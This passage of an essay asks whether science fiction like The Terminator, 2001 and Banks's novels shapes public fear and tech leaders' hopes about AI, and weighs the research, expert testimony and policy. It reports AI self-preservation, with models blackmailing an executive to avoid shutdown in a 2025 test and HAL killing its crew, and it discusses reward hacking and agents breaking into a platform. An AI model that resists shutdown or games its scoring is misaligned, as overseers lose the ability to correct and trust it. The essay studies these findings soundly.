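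One success doesn't make films reliable. People retell this story because the answer was yes, and nobody keeps a list of the times an official looked into a film plot and found nothing. Vessey's staff also did not confirm the film's other premise, that a computer could be unable to tell a simulated war from a real one. They could examine computers that already existed, but nobody can inspect a future superintelligence, so a politician who has just watched *The Terminator* has to ask about the arguments instead.

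### *The Terminator* and the researchers' argument

Many people who worry about AI dislike having their concerns compared to *The Terminator*. A writer called skluug defends the comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on existential risks. The writer argues that the film and the serious concern rest on the same two ideas: we may build AI more powerful than we are, and it may not share our goals. The table compares the first two Terminator films with the usual form of the researchers' argument.

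| Feature | In the films | In the researchers' argument |
|---|---|---|
| Hatred of humans | Skynet regards people as a threat; nobody says that it hates them | Unnecessary |
| Consciousness | Skynet becomes self-aware shortly before it attacks | Unnecessary |
| Robot bodies | Armed machines and cyborgs do the killing | Unnecessary, since an AI could act through computer networks or people |
| Pursuit of a goal | The films hardly mention any goal beyond survival | Central: the AI pursues a goal that people specified badly |
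| Resistance to shutdown | The operators try to pull the plug and Skynet fights back | Likely for most goals, because an AI that is switched off can't achieve them |

Critics of the comparison often say the film is about machines that hate us. skluug quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who described science fiction robots as developing "a deep loathing for humanity", and then quotes the films. In the first film, Skynet "saw all people as a threat", and in the second, it attacks when its operators panic and try to turn it off. This behavior is close to what researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an AI the same reasons to stay switched on, gain resources and remove obstacles.

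The match isn't perfect, because researchers argue that an AI would resist shutdown in order to achieve some other goal, and the *Terminator* films never explain why Skynet wants to survive. *2001* is closer to the argument. HAL kills the crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it, and tells the surviving astronaut, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it."

Consciousness is probably the films' most misleading addition. A chess program defends its king without feeling anything, and an AI could defend its access to electricity in the same way. Someone who learned from *The Terminator* that machines become dangerous when they become conscious might ignore a dangerous machine because it showed no sign of consciousness.

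skluug accepts that the time travel is silly and that the films barely portray superintelligence. Humans and machines fight on fairly equal terms, because there would be no film if the humans had no chance. If that is the objection, skluug argues, the real risk is "worse than Terminator". That is good-story bias again, and here the distortion makes the danger look smaller.

None of this shows that the researchers are right. Two accounts can agree because both are true or because one borrowed from the other, and they can share a mistake. But a critic who mocks the film and refutes its hatred, consciousness and robot armies still has to answer the researchers' argument, which is in the last two rows of the table.

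In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution as violent primates. Female Asian elephants, for example, are among the cleverest animals but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal, and doesn't supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through that process, so they can be intelligent without one. LeCun and Zador conclude that robots will remain under our command even in the worst case, and that we should worry about weapons and lost jobs instead.

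This argument is about AI rather than films, so it could rebut the fear. It is a good argument against the idea that any sufficiently clever machine will *want* to rule us.

The objection that machines have no survival instinct works less well against the researchers' argument, which doesn't assume one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's standard example is a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't fear death, but it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from doing that. LeCun and Zador reply in effect that intelligence will serve whatever goals we set, but in Bostrom's example the danger comes from a calculator doing exactly that. The disagreement is about whether people can specify goals well enough, and correct the machine when they haven't. LeCun and Zador support their optimism partly by citing Asimov's law against harming humans, which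 comes from stories about how such laws go wrong.

### Stories in the training data

LeCun and Zador wrote about machines that have no survival instinct because they never evolved. Today's language models didn't evolve either, but they learn from text written by people, who did, and some of that text is about computers that refuse to be switched off.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains why this might matter. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict how documents continue. To do that well with stories and conversations, it must learn to imitate the characters in them, including fictional robots. Later training turns one such character into the helpful assistant users talk to. Anthropic warns that being an AI comes with "concerning baggage" and gives HAL and the Terminator as examples. When the assistant's situation resembles a film, the model may continue the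 scene as a screenwriter would.

The best-known possible example comes from a 2025 Anthropic test. Claude Opus 4 read a fictional company's emails and learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 96% of runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about equally often, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% of runs. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so these figures are weak evidence of how often models would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

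The headline treats the cause as established, but the technical report doesn't. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think that Claude's safety training hadn't prepared it to act on its own with tools such as email, because the training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They think the model therefore fell back on what its original training text had taught it about how AIs behave, "most likely" from science fiction. They have some evidence for the first part of this explanation. In a similar test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to the character called Claude.

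To test the idea further, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on invented stories in which an AI behaves well. The models misbehaved less, even though the stories were not about blackmail and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. In one experiment, a combination of such stories and documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories that showed an AI handling pressure calmly reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone.

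So stories can change how a model behaves, but this doesn't show that hostile stories caused the misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also cut misbehaviour to about zero without any stories, by training the model on chats in which it advises people about ethical dilemmas. That result doesn't show that a shortage of such chats on the internet caused the blackmail. To test whether hostile fiction was responsible, researchers would have to remove it from the training data, or add more of it, and see what changed.

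Tice, Radmard and colleagues came closest to doing this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained small language models from scratch on different collections of text, then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imagined situations. One collection was ordinary web text. Another had nearly everything about AI removed, including characters like HAL. Others included invented documents in which AIs behave badly or well, and these made up about 1% of the text. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action, before and after further training to be helpful and safe.

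| Text the model learned from | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Web text with AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 21% |
| The same, with the added documents only at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 9% |

The first column supports the worry. Removing text about AI made the models better behaved, and adding text about bad AIs made them worse. But on a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no matching documents, bad examples throughout training made no difference. The second column shows that, surprisingly, after safety training, the model that had read about bad AIs from the start chose the bad action less often than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that safety training can more easily remove behaviour that a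 model has already learned to recognise. When the bad examples came only at the end, the harm persisted.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, either. The filter removed news and research about AI along with the films, and the added documents included research papers and textbook chapters as well as science fiction. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction alone, using old novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. This worked much less well than plain documents about AIs making good decisions. They suggest that too much of a novel is plot and scenery, or that their small models couldn't apply lessons from a gentle story to a crisis. The plain documents also resembled the test questions more closely.

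Factual writing can have similar effects. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's supposed tendency to cheat on its tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The documents contained no demonstrations of cheating, but training on them could either increase or decrease a model's cheating. So if text about dangerous AI is a problem, researchers' warnings and newspaper articles about them are part of it.

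Models can even pick up bad behaviour from stories with no machines in them. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. In other experiments, the models copied helpful characters more readily than dismissive ones, apparently because helpful characters resemble the assistant. The researchers didn't test fictional machines, but if the same is true of them, HAL should be a worse influence than the Terminator, because HAL is a courteous and capable assistant until the crew decide to disconnect it.

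Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who has studied the problem, calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. That seems fair for hostile fiction in particular. The experiments show that text about AI in a model's training data can affect how the model behaves, but nobody has yet removed only the science fiction from a leading model's training data and measured the difference.

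If the effect is real, it creates an odd exception to the debunking argument. Suppose someone starts a baseless rumour that a sound bank is about to fail. Customers who hear it rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Stories about rebellious machines could work similarly, on a much smaller scale. Writers would have told them whether or not AI was going to be dangerous, but the stories may have made AI slightly more dangerous. Joan knows none of this, so it gives her no better reason for her belief. It would only mean that if she turned out to be right, it would not be entirely a coincidence.

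## Whether the argument also undermines optimists and experts

Joan should give up her confident fear of AI, because it came only from a film whose plot didn't depend on the facts. By the same standard, someone whose confidence in AI came only from a novel should give up that confidence. Several people building AI say novels shaped their hopes.

### Hopes that came from novels

They most often name Iain M. Banks, a British novelist who wrote a series about the Culture, a society where superintelligent machines called Minds run nearly everything, nobody has to work, and people have whatever they want. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects the endorsements. Jeff Bezos called Banks "a huge personal favourite", and Mark Zuckerberg picked *The Player of Games* for a public reading list. Those two endorsements show only that the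 men like the books, but Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the series formative and "the best picture of a post-AGI future", meaning a future after artificial general intelligence. Dario Amodei cited *The Player of Games* in an essay about the good that AI could do, and argued that the Culture's values are a winning strategy.

Elon Musk has given Banks the most credit. In 2018 he called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks" (quoted in Carroll, *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*). In a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*, he predicted that within ten years everyone in economies that embrace AI would have what they need or want and money wouldn't matter, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026). According to the historian Ferguson (2026), in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, Musk explicitly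 said in the interview that his ideas about AI's impact came straight from Banks. Ferguson dismisses the predicted future of effortless abundance.

Musk has drawn other lessons from fiction. In a December podcast, translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he credits *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* with rescuing him from a childhood crisis about the meaning of life. In the novel, a computer works out that the answer to everything is 42, but nobody knows what the question was. Musk concluded that people should expand consciousness until they can ask better questions. He drew a lesson about danger from HAL in an October interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, which appears under the same main title in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). HAL had orders to deliver the astronauts to their destination and to hide the purpose of the mission from them, and could obey both by delivering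 them dead. Musk argued that developers therefore shouldn't train an AI system to accept contradictory claims as true.

Jensen Huang objects to science fiction as a guide to the dangers of AI, but he uses it to describe the benefits. At the Computex trade show in 2026, while promoting a laptop chip, he predicted that people would chat all day with AI agents running on their own computers. "Tell me that's not R2D2," he said, as quoted in PC Gamer's *'Tell me that's not R2D2. Tell me that's not robotics'*. This doesn't show that *Star Wars* made Huang an optimist. He may just have wanted an image that everyone would recognise, as may many people who mention Skynet.

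Boucher and McAvan are similarly cautious about the other executives. They think Banks's novels mostly provide a ready-made vision that these executives can use to explain and justify their plans, rather than determining what they believe.

### What AI researchers read

Executives choose their public remarks carefully, so interviews with ordinary researchers may be a better guide to fiction's influence. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard, in *What AI researchers read*, interviewed twenty AI researchers in the UK about their leisure reading. They found that literature played a role in what people researched, why they chose the career, how they bonded with colleagues, how they explained their work, how they thought about ethics, and how they pictured the societies their work might lead to.

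*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon 2022) gives mostly modest examples of fiction's influence on researchers. One researcher says that Asimov's robot stories were a key influence on wanting to work in cognitive robotics. A researcher in network technology recalls that William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made the team think about a cooler interface, though it didn't give them their ideas. A major research centre has named two communal areas after Asimov and Banks, which one researcher took as a sign that she ought to read them. Others mentioned Agatha Christie and *Madame Bovary*.

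Dillon says that stories very rarely inspire inventions directly, and that some famous examples are false. For example, Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a technical magazine in 1945, although people often credit his fiction with the invention.

Twenty people are too few to show how common any of this is, and Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard present the study as a pilot. But fiction's influence on careers could matter even if it never changes a technical decision. If stories about likeable robots draw people into AI, the field will contain a larger share of people who find intelligent machines appealing than the general population does. Researchers' agreement that AI will turn out well would then be weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them would have held that opinion before they learned anything about AI. The same applies to researchers who entered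 the field because a story frightened them.

### Applying the argument to hope

Kahane's form of debunking argument applies equally to hope and fear. Suppose a founder expects superintelligent machines to be kind because the Minds in Iain M. Banks's novels are kind. Banks would have written them that way whether or not real machines were going to be kind, so the process that formed the founder's belief is off-track and the belief is unjustified.

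Good-story bias affects these novels too. Boucher and McAvan point out that each novel follows an agent of Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service, on a dangerous mission. A society where everyone is comfortable has too little conflict for a plot, so the adventure happens at its edges and the success of the Minds is part of the background. Readers get an attractive picture of machines with good values but no evidence that anyone can build them.

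The argument fails against a founder who has other reasons, just as it fails against Martin, who saw *The Terminator* and later studied the arguments. Hassabis has worked on real AI systems for years and could have formed the same hopes without reading Banks. Anyone who accepts this defense of Hassabis should also accept it for a frightened member of the public who has read about AI agents breaking into computers.

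Applying the argument to only one side distorts the estimate of danger, moving it when nothing about AI has changed. In the invented example, the odds of danger start at 1 to 9, or 10%, and public alarm doubles them. If founders are twice as likely to be confident when AI is safe, their confidence halves the odds, which returns the estimate to 10%. Suppose you then learn that fiction would have produced both the alarm and the confidence whether or not AI was dangerous. If you discount both, the estimate stays at 10%. If you discount only the alarm, the founders' confidence still halves the starting odds, to 1 to 18, and the estimate falls to about 5%. If you discount only the confidence, it rises to 18%.

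Once both sides have set the stories aside, one may still have much better evidence than the other. The same stories can also lie behind both optimism and fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute in 2000 in the hope of bringing about the Singularity, a name that the novelist Vernor Vinge popularised for the moment when technological change becomes too fast to follow. Arc quotes Yudkowsky writing in 1998 that he would side with the Singularity if it came down to a choice between it and humanity. He later decided that AI threatened humanity's existence. Science fiction was part of his background before and after he changed his mind, so it doesn't explain the change.

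Ferguson thinks that anyone who wants to understand AI's possible effects has to read science fiction, and that old memories of *The Terminator* don't count. He recommends a writer he considers more realistic than Banks, one who predicted messy, unintended consequences instead of a utopia. But this prediction also comes from fiction, so it needs outside support as much as Musk's does.

### Fear learned from experts

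Many people fear AI because AI researchers have told them to be afraid. Their belief then rests on testimony rather than films, so whether it is justified depends mainly on how reliable the researchers are.

The science writer Philip Ball thinks the public trusts AI experts too readily. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this figure was "not unreasonable". Senator Bernie Sanders told the same programme that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves say such things. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) objects that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger had arrived at the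 number.

That objection is fair, because nobody can practise forecasting human extinction the way weather forecasters practise forecasting rain. A forecaster who says there is a 10% chance of rain can check the next day, and over the years learns whether it rains on about a tenth of such days. Hinton's prize shows that he understands how neural networks learn, which bears on how capable they might become. It is weaker evidence that he can predict whether companies and governments will keep control of them. His remark counts as a second estimate only if he worked out his own figure before hearing Hubinger's.

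Ball is less convincing when he treats Coxon's testimony as worthless. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the recent break-in by OpenAI's agents, and Ball remarks that Coxon needed no inside knowledge to give that answer. But Coxon also said that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had worked with those people, so he was well placed to know what they believed, even if he had no special ability to predict extinction.

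Ball also argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable about AI, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. He includes optimists such as Hassabis, who forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. A poor record should make us less sure of a forecast, but we can't infer from it in which direction the forecast is wrong. A layperson who gave equal weight to Hubinger's 10% and Huang's 0% would arrive at 5%, which is still a very high probability for the end of humanity. She might have good reason to weight them differently, but that reason would have to come from their arguments or their records.

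Someone who blames films could reply that the researchers also got their fear from science fiction and passed it on. Drezner thinks experts turn to fictional examples when a danger is new. But the reply needs evidence that these researchers would not otherwise have been worried, and the interviews in Britain don't provide it. The researchers' arguments are also public, so a critic can examine them directly, which isn't possible with a vague unease picked up from a film in childhood.

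### Who gains from the fear, and who gains from dismissing it

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), Ball offers a rival explanation for the public's fear, arguing that the AI industry itself imposed the story about extinction. On his account, technology companies spent years cultivating the myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. Politicians and journalists had little practice at questioning such people, so the industry set the terms of the debate. Ball thinks the companies also took advantage of the long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines, so fiction would still have contributed to the fear.

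O'Connell (2026) argues in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and serve the industry's need for investment. A company that says its product could end civilisation is also saying it is extremely powerful. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert whom Ball cites, thinks talk of extinction may obscure present harms, whether or not anyone intends it to.

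Ball's explanation is a debunking one, so it needs causal evidence of its own, and that evidence is mixed. Experiments show that headlines about AI catastrophe make people rate it as somewhat more likely, so warnings from the industry probably have some effect. But the industry didn't invent the story. Ball himself mentions the warnings of Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI, and Turing expected machines to take control decades before there was an industry. Ball's explanation accounts better for how widely the fear spread in 2026 than for where it came from. It also applies only to fear of extinction, and explains little about people's worries over fraud or their jobs.

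Some of the people giving these warnings have not welcomed the help of science fiction. According to Hilden's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about AI risk, regards the Terminator as a persistent obstacle.

Ball doesn't think the warnings are purely cynical marketing. He believes Coxon left Anthropic because he was truly worried, and that Hubinger was acting in good faith. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. People who give up a job to warn about AI are harder to dismiss as salesmen, although they may still be wrong.

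People who dismiss the fear can also be accused of self-interest, since many of them have something to sell too. Huang says that those who warn of doom have ulterior reasons, but he has a financial reason to call the fears science fiction, because Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if governments slowed AI down. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, attributes AI researchers' habit of making bold predictions partly to the temptation to exploit the economic and political turmoil around AI. That temptation could explain promises of abundance as easily as warnings of disaster.

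A critic can find a commercial motive for almost any opinion. If Amodei says AI is dangerous, the critic can say he is advertising its power or hoping for rules that hurt his competitors, and if he said it was safe, the critic could say he was reassuring his customers. Since a commercial motive would explain either statement, it gives us no reason to expect one rather than the other. Amodei and Huang both profit when people spend more on AI, so that shared interest can't explain why they disagree about the danger. To show that money explains someone's belief, a critic would need evidence that the belief changed when the person's financial interests did, for example that their estimate of the danger changed soon after they joined or left a company.

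Suppose all these accusations are true, and films frightened the public, the industry exaggerated the danger to attract investors, and Huang denies it to protect his sales. Then we can't learn much from these people's opinions about whether AI is dangerous, and we have to look at the systems. Ball does so when he discusses the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. This is evidence against the idea that the agents overcame strong defences. It is less reassuring about the future, because companies may make careless mistakes with more capable systems too.

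### From the origin of the fear to policy

Before the current debate, ITIF's *Policymakers, Don't Take Your Clues from "Techno-pocalypse" Movies* (2016) argued that wild depictions of technology running amok should not affect policy decisions. Its example was the concern that humans could lose control of AI, but it attributed the then-recent warnings to prominent scientists and other well-known figures, not to filmgoers.

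American legal scholarship contains a fuller version of the argument. Its first claim, based on social science, is that decades of films and series in which machines rebel, malfunction or try to exterminate humanity have turned audiences against AI. It is also a case against three proposals: a pause by the industry, a legal moratorium, and a federal agency that would license advanced AI. A pause might be hard to lift because of status quo bias, people's tendency to prefer whatever arrangement they already have. Licensing might slow innovation and make the country less competitive. The conclusion is that nobody should make these decisions without first accounting for the influence of science fiction.

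The objections to pauses and licences don't depend on the claim about films. If licensing would stop small companies from competing with large ones, it would do so whether voters' fears came from films or from research. And if licensing would work well, it would still do so if people supported it for a foolish reason. The worry about status quo bias also applies in both directions, because having no licensing agency is itself a status quo that people may be reluctant to change even when they should.

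An opponent of AI laws can therefore make the case without mentioning films. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends restraint in lawmaking by citing the limits of forecasting and the risk of regulatory capture, in which companies gain influence over the agency meant to control them. It concludes that the law must not chase technology, however fast technology moves. Supporters of regulation can dispute this argument, but not by explaining where anyone's beliefs came from.

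We can properly use the claim that fears of AI come from science fiction to correct opinion polls when politicians treat them as evidence of danger or as a reason to act, but we then need to know how large the correction should be. In the autumn of 2026, about 80% of Americans thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Even if a third of them thought so only because of films, which is far more than surveys of viewing habits suggest, about 53% of Americans would still hold that view.

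A fair correction for fiction's influence would also cover reassuring stories. ORF, an Indian think tank, describes how the European Parliament once recommended treating Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as directed at the designers, producers and operators of robots. In contrast to ITIF, ORF argues that governments can use science fiction to inform policy on new technologies. That seems reasonable for thinking of possibilities, but risky for judging which ones are likely.

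### How much risk is acceptable

Suppose two people agree that advanced AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and would otherwise cure many diseases, but only one wants to go ahead. They may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risk, and an expert on neural networks has no special authority to settle that. In a democracy, the people who would bear the risk normally have a say in whether to accept it.

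Perhaps *WALL-E* helped convince the second person that she would hate to live in a world where machines do everything, however well they do it. The debunking argument doesn't work against her in the way it works against Joan, because it requires a fact that the film would have missed. It's much less clear how *WALL-E* could be wrong about what she wants than how it could be wrong about what AI will do. Similarly, governments don't ignore people whose support for space exploration came from *Star Trek*.

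Fear has also contributed to laws that most people now value. In *The Rule of Law, Science Fiction and Fears of Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2022) traces three influential accounts of the rule of law to the fears of the men who wrote them. John Locke feared arbitrary power in the hands of a king or the Pope, A. V. Dicey feared the growth of government departments that made decisions outside the courts, and Friedrich Hayek feared totalitarian control. Burgess expects that fears of AI, which science fiction has heightened, may shape the rule of law in a similar way. Locke had lived through a civil war, which is a better reason for fear than a film. But we can value the principle that officials must obey known rules without sharing any of these fears, and we can likewise judge rules for AI by what they would do.

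However, preferences often depend on factual beliefs, which can be mistaken. Someone who wants to ban only conscious machines because of *The Terminator* would probably want a different law if she learned that other machines can be dangerous too. A preference also doesn't automatically override everyone else's interests. Patients waiting for a cure and people in other countries have a stake in how fast AI develops too.

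Who should make decisions about AI is a separate question from how likely AI is to cause extinction. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies should have so much power to shape the future, whether or not AI will kill everyone. A person could accept Huang's estimate of 0% and still object to that power.

If fiction has distorted what people want, there are better remedies than ignoring their views. For people who struggle to picture good futures with AI, as the Budapest students did, Vicsek and Pinter suggest backcasting, which means describing a future they would like and working backwards to the steps that would lead to it. They warn that these exercises will achieve little unless the results reach the wider public. A simpler method would be to ask people which AI laws they want and why, correct any specific errors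 in their reasons, and ask them again.
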